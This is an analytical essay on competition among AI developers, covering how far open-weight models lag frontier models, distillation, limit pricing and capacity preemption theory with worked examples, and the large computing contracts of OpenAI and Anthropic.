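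The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open and closed models on cyberattack tasks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months earlier. AISI also tested it on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. It got about as far as a model from nearly seven months earlier. In 2025, AISI had measured lags of six to ten months.

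The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields and found it about eight months behind the leading models.

| Measured by | Tests | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index | 3 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | Five fields, DeepSeek V4 Pro only | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index | 4 months |
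| AISI, July 2026 | Cyberattacks | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyberattacks | 6–7 months |

The tests differ too much for the table to show whether the lag is growing. It does suggest that four months is at the low end.

Estimates of the gap differ partly because they use different tests. V4 Pro was only about two months behind on the results that DeepSeek published. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing any results and included some private ones, which developers can't easily train for. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private benchmarks more widely and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that some outside companies run open models badly, which may exaggerate the gap on private tests.

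Easy tests also hide a lead. V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one mathematics contest, where neither had much room to do better. On a private programming test, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 78%. CAISI's overall ratings imply that GPT-5.5 would complete about 93% of the tasks on which V4 Pro had a 50% chance.

An average can also miss a sudden jump by the leaders. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would match the large gains in cyber capability that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. That July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a stronger model, Kimi K3. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In another test, the best American models took full control of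 the target in about 20 of 41 cases, and Kimi K3 did so in none.

### Time at the top

Another measure is how long each model keeps first place. After its release in March 2023, GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for 352 days. Between February 2024 and June 2026 the leading model changed 17 times, and Epoch AI finds that the median leader stayed in first place for about seven weeks. The longest lead since GPT-4's was 98 days, by OpenAI's o1.

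This makes the companies' leads look shorter than they were. The model that o1 overtook was OpenAI's own o1-mini, which had led for 96 days, so OpenAI was ahead for 194 days in a row. Some of the other changes in the lead were tiny. GPT-5 Pro overtook GPT-5 by half a point, well within the margin of error. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had taken first place from GPT-5.5 Pro by one point, but in Epoch AI's later scores, GPT-5.5 Pro was back in front by 0.3 points.

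OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made all 17 of these models, and all three already had large language models in 2023. The turnover is therefore good evidence of actual competition between established developers, but it provides very little evidence about whether a new company could join them.

### Developers with the best price for their quality

The OECD's economic frontier takes account of price as well as performance, and the number of developers on it rose from two to eight in three years. From January 2024 to April 2026, the number of developers making language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 to 47, and the number of models on offer rose from 22 to 453. Entry into the wider market has evidently been easy, but for most of these companies, a rival beats everything they offer on price or quality.

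The OECD compares prices per token (a short piece of text), but models use different numbers of tokens for the same job. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost from 53% less to 41% more than a similar OpenAI model, depending on the benchmark. A developer can also be on the frontier and lose money on every sale, so we can't tell from the count how many of the eight could survive there.

### What a lead is worth

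Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on a model, has a four-month lead, and earns nothing from the model once a follower matches it. It must then make $250 million a month during the lead, after the cost of serving and winning customers. With development cost *D* and a lead of *T* months, the margin it needs each month is *D/T*:

| Lead | Margin needed per month |
|---|---|
| 7 weeks | About $620 million |
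| 4 months | $250 million |
| 8 months | $125 million |

How hard it is to recover $250 million a month depends on the developer's size. At its margin of 66 cents per dollar of sales in the first half of 2026, Anthropic would need sales of about $380 million a month, roughly a tenth of its monthly average over the first nine months of the year. Thinking Machines Lab, with sales of a little over $100 million a year, could not come close to recovering $1 billion in four months. Fast followers are therefore a bigger problem for a new leader with few customers than for a dominant one, although a dominant developer would also have much larger research bills.

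The calculation underestimates what the developer makes after a follower catches up, because customers don't all leave that day. If the developer made $150 million a month during its lead and $50 million a month for the next eight months, it would still recover the $1 billion.

It is too generous in another respect, because a follower can take customers long before it catches up. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that most business tasks don't need the best model. In July 2026, Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models. OpenRouter is not typical of the market, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that most people who use Claude probably don't do so through it. But customers can save a lot by using a follower's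 model. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI calculates that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. A leader can charge a premium for work that followers can't yet do, and it may have to recover most of its development costs from that work.

A leader can also renew its lead. If it spends another $1 billion every four months, a follower that is always four months behind will never catch up. Epoch AI finds roughly this pattern between countries. Every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 has been American, while Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average and never by less than four. A short lag therefore doesn't rule out permanent leadership, but it makes leadership expensive, at $3 billion a year in this example, just as replacing plants early is expensive in Stiglitz's model.

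### Catching up by distillation

Many followers have far less computing power than the leaders. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI. Followers can avoid some of that expense by copying what the leaders discover. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day it appeared would have to train a model, which might take three months of a four-month lag.

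Distillation probably helps followers more than imitating published ideas does, because it benefits the company with the weaker model and does little for the leader. Epoch AI estimates, from patchy evidence, that distillation can reduce the computing needed several-fold, though not tenfold. When DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into a version of roughly similar size when running, the copy scored 72.6% on a mathematics contest and 62.1% on a set of difficult science questions, compared with 79.8% and 71.5% for the original. The smallest copy scored only 28.9% and 33.8%. Distilled models may also do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use, in which case benchmarks would understate the followers' lag.

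A follower needs little text from the leader to distil its model, which means training on that model's outputs. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of training on Claude's outputs, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens. However, a follower must still train its model by trial and error on long tasks, which requires its own computing power and staff.

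A follower that relies on distillation also depends on the leader to keep selling its best models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may help explain Kimi K3's weak results on cyberattacks. This is plausible because the public versions of the American models have safeguards against such requests, so Moonshot could not easily have trained on their answers. UK AISI and CAISI tested the American models with those safeguards switched off. If this explanation is right, a dominant developer could lengthen some of its leads by restricting access to its models, and followers pose less of a threat than their current lag suggests.

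### A follower is not a new entrant

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai already have research teams, computers and customers. Like an airline that already serves both ends of a route, they have sunk most of the costs of entry, so their lag of several months measures how quickly an established company can improve its product. A company that starts from nothing takes much longer to catch up. Anthropic took about three years, and xAI took 19 months.

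A dominant developer would therefore face strong pressure if today's followers stayed in the market, and much less if they left. How quickly they catch up now doesn't show whether they would stay. They may leave if they can't earn enough to pay for the next model, and any replacement would be years behind the leader instead of months.

Public scores also leave out models that developers haven't released. Epoch AI lists an unreleased Google DeepMind system and an early version of Mythos Preview without any score. Suppose a leader finishes a model, tests it for three months and then releases it, and a follower matches it four months after that. The public record shows a lag of four months, but the follower was seven months behind. The leader can sell the model without an equal for only four months, but that short lag could partly reflect its careful testing. Followers may also hold models back,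 which would bring the public lag closer to the real one.

### If AI speeds up AI research

AI systems that do AI research could lengthen these lags. Epoch AI thinks the gains so far are perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and expects that to change within a few years. A leader could then pull away even if its advantage in computing power stayed the same, because it would have better models to do the research and could run more of them. The OECD likewise lists self-improving AI among the reasons leadership in foundation models might become durable.

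Faster research could widen the gap in scores without lengthening the lag in months. Suppose the frontier rises by 15 points a year, close to its recent pace on Epoch AI's index, and a follower is four months, or 5 points, behind. The leader's models then become good enough to double the speed of its research. The follower reaches the same level four months later, by which time the leader has gained another 10 points. If the follower's research also doubles in speed, the follower can gain those 10 points in four months. The lag is still four months, but the score gap has doubled. The leader has no more time than before to test its models, though it may be able to charge more for them because the alternatives are worse by comparison.

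The lag grows if the follower has too few computers to get the full benefit. If its research runs only one and a half times as fast as before, the follower gains 22.5 points a year while the leader gains 30. After a year, a four-month lag grows to seven months.

Followers could speed up sooner if the leader sold them the models it used for its own research. A dominant developer might prefer to keep those models to itself, which would also leave followers with no new models to distil. But it would then lose the revenue from its best product, so it could afford this only if its older models still earned enough to fund its next model.

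## Pricing to keep rivals out

A dominant developer that expected a follower to match its model within months could cut its prices now, hoping the follower would decide the market was not worth entering. It would give up some profit now to protect its later profit, and the more it gave up, the less it would have left for safety research.

### The classical limit price

Economists have discussed this strategy since at least 1949, when Joe Bain observed that established sellers often avoid raising prices to the most profitable level "for fear of thereby attracting new entry to the industry" (quoted in *Dynamic limit pricing*).

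The low price deters an entrant only if it changes what the entrant expects to earn. In a 1958 review of books by Bain and the Italian economist Paolo Sylos Labini, Franco Modigliani assumed that established firms keep their output unchanged when a newcomer arrives, which he called "Sylos's postulate". The newcomer's output then adds to theirs and pushes the price down.

Suppose again that demand is *P* = 100 − *Q* and each unit costs 10. An entrant must also pay a fixed cost of 225 a year. If the incumbent sells *q* units whatever happens, an entrant that adds *x* units earns

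(90 − *q* − *x*)*x*

before its fixed cost. It does best with *x* = (90 − *q*)/2, which earns ((90 − *q*)/2)². That is exactly 225 when *q* is 60, so an incumbent that sells 60 units leaves an entrant nothing to gain. The entrant would sell 15 units, the price would fall to 25, and its margin of 15 a unit would only just cover the fixed cost.

The incumbent therefore charges 40 and earns 1,800 a year before its own fixed costs. Without any threat of entry, it would charge 55 and earn 2,025. Potential competition has lowered the incumbent's price by more than a quarter but reduced its profit by only 11%. In a perfectly contestable market with the same fixed cost, the price would be about 12.6 and the incumbent would make no profit. The two theories differ in what the entrant expects the incumbent to keep unchanged, which is its price in Baumol's theory and its output in Modigliani's.

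In this example the limit price is 10 + 2√*F*, where *F* is the entrant's fixed cost. If *F* fell from 225 to 100, the limit price would be 30 and the incumbent would earn 1,400. The limit price does not depend on the size of the market. If demand grew to *P* = 120 − *Q*, the incumbent would have to sell 80 units to keep the price at 40, and its profit would rise to 2,400. Without the threat of entry it would earn 3,025, so it would be giving up more profit than before to keep the entrant out.

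Sylos Labini did not consider his assumption a postulate. In *Franco Modigliani and oligopoly* (Sylos Labini, 2005), he writes that it holds only in some market conditions, and that he meant his theory to explain how prices change as an economy grows. Rancan (2015), in *The Origin of the Sylos Postulate*, agrees that Modigliani neglected this aim and took up only the part of the theory about long-run price and output.

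### Why the entrant might not believe it

An incumbent that has kept its price low can still cut its output once a rival has entered. In the example, if the entrant sells 15 units, the incumbent earns 900 by staying at 60 units but would earn about 1,400 by cutting back to 37.5. An entrant that foresees this will not be deterred by the 60 units. If each firm chooses its output taking the other's as given, each sells 30 units and earns 900, which leaves the entrant 675 after its fixed cost. It enters whether the incumbent charged 40 or 55 beforehand, so the incumbent might as well have charged 55.

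In *Potential Competition, Limit Pricing, and Price Elevation from Exclusionary Conduct*, Hall credits James Friedman with an early version of this objection, from 1979. Hall argues that an incumbent can deter entry only by doing something irreversible that changes the market the entrant will face. A low price can do this if it attracts customers who would find it costly to switch. The entrant must then offer those customers a discount or a better product, either of which reduces its profit.

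Even an incumbent that can commit to its output will not always set a limit price. Its ordinary monopoly price may already be too low to attract an entrant, in which case the threat of entry doesn't change what it charges. Or keeping the entrant out may be less profitable than sharing the market. In the example, an incumbent that could commit to its output would use a limit price only if the entrant's fixed cost was between about 43 and 506. If the fixed cost was higher, it could charge the monopoly price of 55 without attracting entry, and if it was lower, it would earn more, about 1,013, by committing to 45 units and letting the entrant in.

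Hall tests the theory on Microsoft, using a model he developed with two colleagues. They calculated that without a threat of entry, Microsoft would have charged $354 for Windows and Office together. The actual price in 2002 was $143. At that price, a rival that built a complete replacement for both could expect revenue worth about $38 billion, roughly what the project would have cost. Hall concludes that Microsoft held its price down to keep such a rival out.

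If that is right, the threat of entry saved each customer over $200, even though no rival entered. Microsoft was still left with revenue worth $153 billion, compared with $191 billion if entry had been impossible. But the estimate rests on a calculated price that nobody ever charged. The model also implies that Microsoft would have earned $148 billion, only 3% less, if it had let the rival in, so a modest error in the demand estimates could reverse the conclusion that deterrence was worthwhile.

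### A low price as a signal of low cost

In *Limit Pricing and Entry under Incomplete Information* (1982), Milgrom and Roberts accept that an entrant who knows everything would ignore the incumbent's current price. But an entrant usually doesn't know the incumbent's costs, and a low price may reveal something about them.

Suppose the incumbent's unit cost is either 10 or 40, and only the incumbent knows which. The entrant's unit cost is 40, and its fixed cost is still 225. Before paying that fixed cost, the entrant would earn 100 against a low-cost incumbent and 400 against a high-cost one, so entry is profitable only if the incumbent's cost is high. The entrant sees the incumbent's price for a year and then decides whether to enter.

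A low-cost incumbent would like to charge 55, its monopoly price. A high-cost incumbent would prefer 70, but it could pretend to have low costs by charging 55. Pretending would cost it 225 in the first year. If the entrant were fooled and stayed away, the incumbent would gain 500 in the second year, earning 900 alone instead of 400 against a rival. A price of 55 therefore doesn't prove that the incumbent has low costs.

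A low-cost incumbent can prove its costs are low only by charging a price that a high-cost incumbent could not afford to copy, which here is about 47.6. Charging this price costs the firm about 54 in the first year but saves it 425 in the second by keeping the entrant out. A high-cost incumbent instead charges 70 and lets the entrant in.

The entrant then makes the same choices it would have made if it had known the incumbent's costs, so the threat has lowered the low-cost firm's price without changing whether anyone enters. But if the entrant already thinks the incumbent is more than about 58% likely to have low costs, low-cost and high-cost incumbents can both charge 55 and the entrant will stay out, even when it should have entered. Roberts and Milgrom find that entry can be less likely, equally likely or more likely than with full information.

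A dominant AI developer could use its prices to signal its costs, since outsiders can't see how much computing a secret model needs to answer a request. An entrant planning to sell a similar model for less would want to know those costs, but the founders of a laboratory pursuing a different method would have much less reason to care.

The theory also fits a market with one incumbent better than today's AI frontier, which has several. *Oligopoly Limit Pricing* (Ramey, 1991) extends it to several incumbents who all know something about the industry's costs. Because they can't coordinate to deceive an entrant, the threat of entry need not distort their prices. Low prices from three or four rival developers are therefore weak evidence that any of them is trying to signal low costs to potential entrants.

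*A Model of Dynamic Limit Pricing* (Gedge, Roberts and Sweeting, 2014) lets the incumbent repeat its signal and applies the result to airlines, where it offers one explanation for early fare cuts. Repetition matters in the two-year example because a high-cost firm has more to gain from pretending to have low costs when the future is longer. If the entrant's decision affected two later years instead of one, the low-cost firm would have to charge about 38.4 in the first year to prove that its costs are low.

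An incumbent may also want a reputation for fighting entrants. *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) shows that a costly price war against an early entrant can be rational if it discourages later ones. A developer facing 40 new laboratories would gain more from this reputation than one facing a single challenger. But a price war requires an entrant with a product to undercut, and most neolabs don't have one.

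By the end of the 1980s, economists had several competing accounts of potential competition. In the traditional one, an incumbent can keep high profits indefinitely where entry is difficult. In later models of dynamic limit pricing, its protection is only temporary. In the pure form of contestability theory, it earns no excess profit. A fourth view holds that large firms are large mainly because they are efficient, so strategic behavior isn't needed to explain their position. A dominant developer could count on a lasting safety budget under the traditional account, and under the fourth for as long as it stayed more efficient than its rivals.

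### What has happened to AI prices

OpenAI's list prices for its flagship general-purpose model fell steeply between 2023 and 2025. The prices are in dollars per million tokens, and developers charge separately for the text a customer sends and the text the model produces.

| OpenAI model | Released | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $30 | $60 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | $10 | $30 |
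| GPT-4o | May 2024 | $5 | $15 |
| GPT-4o, updated | August 2024 | $2.50 | $10 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | $1.25 | $10 |

GPT-5 was a far better model than GPT-4 and cost about 91% less for a job with three input tokens for every output token. Google cut the price of Gemini 1.5 Pro by more than half in October 2024. Anthropic charged $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens for its largest models from March 2024 until November 2025, when it launched Claude Opus 4.5 at $5 and $25. But Gemini 3 Pro cost more than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

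The OECD's quality-adjusted price index fell by nearly 80% from January 2024 to April 2026, with sharp declines in every part of the market, including coding. A later version of *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis) reports that the price of intelligence has fallen roughly a thousandfold. The two figures differ so much that neither is much use without its period and method.

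Customers have not necessarily been paying less. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025), a summary of a talk on the same research, reports that prices weighted by use stayed relatively flat. That would happen if customers kept moving to newer and better models instead of buying old ones at a discount. The OECD notes that AI agents, which work through long tasks on their own, use far more tokens per task. Quality-adjusted prices can therefore fall while revenue per token holds steady and revenue per customer rises, so falling prices alone are weak evidence that a leader's rents are disappearing.

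AI developers provide some access free or below cost. OpenAI has offered a free version of ChatGPT since 2022. It also sells subscriptions at a flat monthly price, so a heavy user can cost more to serve than they pay. Sam Altman said in January 2025 that OpenAI was losing money on its $200-a-month plan because subscribers used it more than expected, which sounds more like a mistake than a strategy. Anthropic's free access cost it up to about 4% of revenue in the first half of 2026, based on figures in Tom's Hardware.

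### Four explanations for falling prices

Prices may have fallen because models became cheaper to run, or because developers were competing with existing rivals, trying to win customers early and earn more from them later (penetration pricing), or trying to deter entrants. These explanations have different consequences for safety. If costs fell as fast as prices, a leader's margin would be intact. Competition with existing rivals would shrink that margin, but a dominant firm without close rivals would not face this pressure. Price cuts would show that the threat of entry costs an incumbent money only if they were meant to deter entrants.

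The explanations predict different margins and different timing:

| Explanation | Margin over running costs | When prices fall |
|---|---|---|
| Lower costs | Steady or rising | After chips or models become more efficient |
| Actual rivalry | Falling | After a rival's release |
| Penetration pricing | Low at first, higher later | Early in a product's life, with or without an entrant in sight |
| Deterrence | Lower than the incumbent would otherwise choose | Before a particular entrant arrives |

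Known margins look too high for a developer that is pricing to keep rivals out. Tom's Hardware calculated that Anthropic's margin over the cost of serving customers was 85%. Under the standard rule, as Hall gives it, a seller maximises its current profit when its margin, as a share of price, equals one divided by the elasticity of demand (the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%). A margin of 85% fits an elasticity of about 1.18. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimates short-run elasticities "just above one", which is close to that figure.

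The match may be a coincidence. The estimates are preliminary, and a single developer usually faces more elastic demand than the whole market, because its customers can go to rivals. Anthropic's 85% margin also excludes the fees it pays partners who sell its models, and some of those fees rise with each sale. Still, a company holding down its prices to keep others out should have a thinner margin than this. Part of the margin also has to cover research and training, so not all of it is rent.

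Price differences support the same conclusion. Demirer and colleagues find that open-weight models cost 90% less than closed models of the same intelligence. Nagle and Yue (2025) report that closed models still handled 80% of tokens on OpenRouter, at an average of six times the price of open models, which implies that they received about 96% of spending there. OpenRouter accounts for just under 1% of the market, so the share may be different elsewhere. But developers trying to make entry unattractive would be unlikely to set prices that entrants could undercut by so much.

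The timing of price cuts fits lower costs and actual rivalry better than an attempt to prevent entry. Anthropic cut its price by two-thirds when it launched Opus 4.5, six days after Google launched Gemini 3 Pro. Opus 4.5 may also have cost less to run, so the timing alone can't show whether rivalry or lower costs led to the cut. Prices also moved in early 2025, after a new competitor, DeepSeek, released its R1 model. If developers were cutting prices to prevent entry, they failed, because dozens of new developers entered anyway.

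Penetration pricing is harder to dismiss, especially for free access and subscriptions. It makes sense only if the customers stay. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) finds that new models on OpenRouter gain users quickly and settle at a stable level within weeks, and that many apps use several models at once. Demirer and colleagues, who also have data from Microsoft's cloud service Azure, find that most firms still concentrate their use on one model. More firms have tried several, but to the researchers this looks like experimentation. An early discount might therefore win lasting business from such a firm, but it would soon be wasted on an app that already switches between models.

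A firm may also have more than one reason to charge a low price. *The economics of predation* (Besanko, Doraszelski and Kryukov, 2011) models firms whose costs fall as they gain experience. Each sale lowers the seller's future costs and denies its rival the same experience, so firms in the model routinely set prices that look predatory. An AI developer that learns from its users would have a similar reason to price aggressively, even if it had never considered deterring rivals.

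Hall's method can be used to separate these motives. An economist would calculate the price that a monopolist facing no threat of entry would charge, allowing for the value of winning customers early. If the actual price were lower, the difference could be an attempt to deter rivals. For AI, this would require data that developers rarely publish, namely each model's running costs over time and the rate at which customers leave. It would also help to know whether a developer cut prices between a challenger's announcement and its first product, and only on the services the challenger planned to sell. If the developer raised those prices again after the challenger gave up, lower costs could not explain the cuts.

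### Releasing less instead of charging less

A developer can also make itself harder to replace by controlling what it discloses. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) model an incumbent that sells to a deployer, such as the coding company Cursor, which adapts the incumbent's AI model and offers it to users. A second developer offers a competing model in the next period at a fixed low fee.

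The incumbent chooses a high or low fee and a level of openness, which covers everything from documentation to published weights. Openness makes its model cheaper to adapt, so the deployer uses it more. But published tools and details also make the rival's model cheaper to adapt later. Against this, the deployer gains experience with the incumbent's model, which is useless with the rival's. It stays with the incumbent if

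*kQ* ≥ *η*,

where *Q* is how much work the deployer puts into adapting the model in the first period, *k* is how much it learns from the resulting use, and *η* is the incumbent's openness.

Xu and colleagues find three strategies. With weak learning, the incumbent charges the high fee, opens its model fully and accepts that it will lose the customer ("harvest"). With stronger learning, it keeps the high fee but discloses less ("defend"). With stronger learning still, it charges the low fee to encourage use, and the deployer's experience then allows it to be fairly open without losing the customer ("dominate"). One of their numerical examples has a high fee of 2.5, a low fee of 0.5 and a maximum openness of 1.5. Working it through for three values of *k* gives:

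| Learning (*k*) | Best strategy | Fee in first period | Openness | Profit over both periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.5 | 7.8 |
| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | 7.9 |
| 0.25 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.29 | 9.0 |

At *k* = 0.20, the incumbent cuts its openness by more than three-quarters to gain about 1% in profit. Outside observers would see the developer become more secretive while its prices stayed the same, and they might not connect this with competition. The developer could describe the secrecy as a safety measure, and it might also serve that purpose.

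In the main version of the model, the rival enters whatever the incumbent does, so the incumbent sets its price to keep a customer, not to prevent entry. In an extension, the rival faces a cost of entry and the incumbent must publish binding terms before the rival decides whether to enter, which can change the best strategy. Binding terms remove the old objection to limit pricing, which is that the incumbent can raise its price once the threat of entry has passed. API prices don't normally bind a developer in this way, though a long contract with a large customer could.

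The model assumes that the two developers' AI models are about equally capable, so it describes a follower that has already caught up. It also assumes that the deployer considers only its current profit. A deployer that worried about depending on one supplier could use a second AI model from the start, as many of the apps in Fradkin's data do. Xu and colleagues find that if the deployer's experience carries over to the rival's AI model, the incumbent has more trouble keeping the deployer.

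## Building computing capacity ahead of rivals

Economists call it capacity preemption when a firm builds early so that a later entrant would find too little profit left. A new data centre or a ten-year chip contract is harder to reverse than a price cut, which a sensible challenger may ignore because the incumbent can raise prices again as soon as the challenger gives up.

### Why the threat has to be believable

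Michael Spence argued in 1977 that an incumbent could keep rivals out by building more capacity than it normally used and threatening to use all of it if one entered. Dixit's 1979 working paper, which became *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (1980), treated entry as a game in which the incumbent tries to influence what the entrant expects. According to the lecture notes *Entry Deterrence and Predation*, Dixit attributed the idle capacity in Spence's argument to a threat that a rational incumbent would not carry out.

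Suppose again that demand is *P* = 100 − *Q* and each unit costs 10 to produce. Each unit of output now also needs a unit of capacity, which costs 30 and has no other use. An entrant pays another 144 to enter. If neither firm builds early, each sells 20 units at a price of 60 and earns 400. The entrant keeps 256 after its entry cost, so it enters.

Now suppose the incumbent first builds enough capacity to sell 36 units. The entrant's best choice is then to sell 12 units at a price of 52. At a margin of 12 a unit, it earns 144, which only just covers the cost of entry. The incumbent's threat to use all its capacity is believable because it has already paid for it, so selling another unit costs the incumbent 10, compared with 40 for the entrant. If the entrant sells 12 units, the incumbent would like to sell 39, so it would certainly use its capacity for all 36.

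The entrant stays away, and the incumbent sells its 36 units at 64 and earns 864. Without any threat, it would have built 30 units of capacity, charged 70 and earned 900. If it had built 30 units and let the entrant in, it would have earned 450. Deterrence therefore costs it only 4% of the profit it would have earned without a threat. It also uses all the capacity it built, so an outsider would see no obvious waste.

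The result depends on the entry cost:

| Entry cost | Incumbent's capacity | Incumbent's profit | Does the rival enter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 225 or more | 30 | 900 | No |
| 144 | 36 | 864 | No |
| 100 | 40 | 800 | No |
| Under 100 | 30 | 450 | Yes |

The incumbent would never use more than 40 units against a rival, so once the entry cost falls below 100, no believable amount of capacity keeps the rival out. The incumbent's profit then drops by almost half. A dominant AI developer might likewise keep most of its rents while distillation and cheaper training gradually make entry easier, and then suddenly lose many of them.

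In Spence's model, the incumbent holds idle capacity when the entry cost is very low. If that cost were 25, the incumbent would build capacity for 50 units, sell 45 while it was alone and threaten to sell all 50 if another firm entered. An entrant facing 50 units would only break even. But once the entrant had arrived, the incumbent would earn more by selling 40, and the entrant would make 75 after its entry cost. An entrant that works this out will enter, and the incumbent will earn just 100.

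Idle capacity can still deter entry in some markets. Jeremy Bulow, John Geanakoplos and Paul Klemperer showed in 1985 that this depends on the shape of demand. With the straight demand line used here, an incumbent wants to sell less when a rival sells more. If the demand curve flattens as total sales grow, each extra unit lowers the price by less, and the incumbent may want to sell more after entry than before. It would then use its idle capacity. *Capacity Precommitment as a Barrier to Entry* (Deneckere and Faith, 2000) finds that an incumbent may also hold idle capacity when firms compete on price after building capacity.

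Uncertainty about demand makes deterrence more expensive because the incumbent has to build more capacity. Suppose buyers are equally likely to be willing to pay 6 more or 6 less per unit than expected, and the entrant chooses its output after finding out which. If the incumbent built 36 units of capacity, the entrant would earn 153 on average, enough to make entry worthwhile.

A rich entrant can also use capacity against the incumbent. In *Capacity, Entry, and Forward Induction*, Ramey models an incumbent that could avoid fixed costs by leaving the market. An entrant can then commit to so much capacity that the incumbent prefers to leave. To prevent this, the incumbent typically has to build less capacity at the start. Meta or a government might be able to make such a commitment, but a newly founded laboratory probably could not.

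An incumbent's capacity protects it only while the equipment lasts. Eaton and Lipsey (1980) argue in *Exit Barriers are Entry Barriers* that a firm defending its market will often buy more durable equipment, maintain it better or replace it sooner than it would if it were minimising its costs. The early plant replacement in Stiglitz's model is an example.

### Chemicals, pigment and aluminium

Firms seem to build excess capacity to deter entry less often than the theory might suggest. Lieberman (1987), in *Excess Capacity as a Barrier to Entry*, studied investment in 38 chemical products and found that incumbents rarely did so and generally invested in similar ways to entrants. *Empirical studies of entry and exit*, a survey of more than 70 studies from eleven countries, found little evidence that excess capacity impedes entry. Entry was slower, however, where a plant of efficient size required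 a lot of capital.

The incumbent in Dixit's model uses all 36 of its units, so a search for idle plants would miss it. Lieberman's finding that entrants invested in much the same way as incumbents is therefore more informative than a finding about idle plants. But it can't show how many firms considered entering a market, saw how much capacity there was and stayed out.

Lieberman's *Postentry Investment and Market Structure in the Chemical Processing Industries* (1987) found that incumbents in highly concentrated industries invested faster after a newcomer entered, but slowed their investment to make room when another incumbent expanded. A newcomer to a concentrated industry therefore had some reason to expect incumbents to respond aggressively, even if none had built a plant in advance to deter entry.

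Courts and regulators have struggled to tell preemption from ordinary growth. In 1945 an American appeals court ruled that Alcoa had illegally monopolised aluminium, partly because it kept expanding before anyone else could enter. Alcoa said it was only preparing for rising demand. In the 1970s DuPont had a cheaper way than its rivals to make titanium dioxide, a white pigment, and planned to expand until it supplied more than half of the American market. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused it of attempted monopolisation but dismissed the case in 1980, accepting that the expansion made sense for a company with lower costs in a growing market.

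### How much the developers have promised to buy

*OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), from the newsletter AIStockWire, tallies signed contracts for AI computing. Microsoft and Meta come next after OpenAI and Anthropic, with about $71 billion and $65 billion. The figures are face values that include optional amounts. They exclude the data centres that large technology companies build for themselves, so the 89% is not a share of all AI computing.

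| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Signed contracts | $730.4 billion | $671.5 billion |
| Non-cancellable | None known | $441.7 billion |
| Partly cancellable | $42.4 billion | $218 billion |
| Remainder | $688 billion, terms undisclosed | About $12 billion |

The terms of a computing contract matter more for deterrence than its total value. If a developer must pay for computers whether or not it uses them, using them adds little to its costs, just as in Dixit's example. Anthropic owes minimum payments of this kind to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Its deal with SpaceX commits it to much less, because Anthropic can leave on 90 days' notice. A potential entrant can't tell how firmly most of OpenAI's contracts bind the company.

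OpenAI has announced more spending on computing than its known contracts cover. Sam Altman said in 2025 that the company was committed to spending $1.4 trillion on 30 gigawatts of computing, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI signs $12.9 billion computing deal with Nvidia challenger Cerebras*. That is nearly twice the value of the contracts that AIStockWire could find a year later. Still, OpenAI has signed contracts quickly. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* reports that by April 2026 the company had reached its 2029 target of ten gigawatts of American capacity, with three of those gigawatts contracted in the previous 90 days.

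Mint reports that about half of Anthropic's $900.9 billion in commitments, which include data centre leases, falls due by the end of 2030. Such commitments would make it costly for a dominant developer to hold a model back. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered everything. If delaying a model by three months left a tenth of that capacity idle, the company would waste about $2.6 billion.

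### Deterrence or ordinary demand?

Anthropic gives investors a simpler reason for these purchases. In its prospectus, described in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, it predicts that demand for advanced AI will be "limited principally by the availability of compute". Anthropic has an incentive to say this because it is selling shares, but its accounts support the claim. Its revenue per dollar spent on computing rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that revenue in that quarter was up 1,368% on a year earlier, while computing costs were up 300%. If Anthropic had built too much capacity, its computing costs would probably have grown faster than its revenue.

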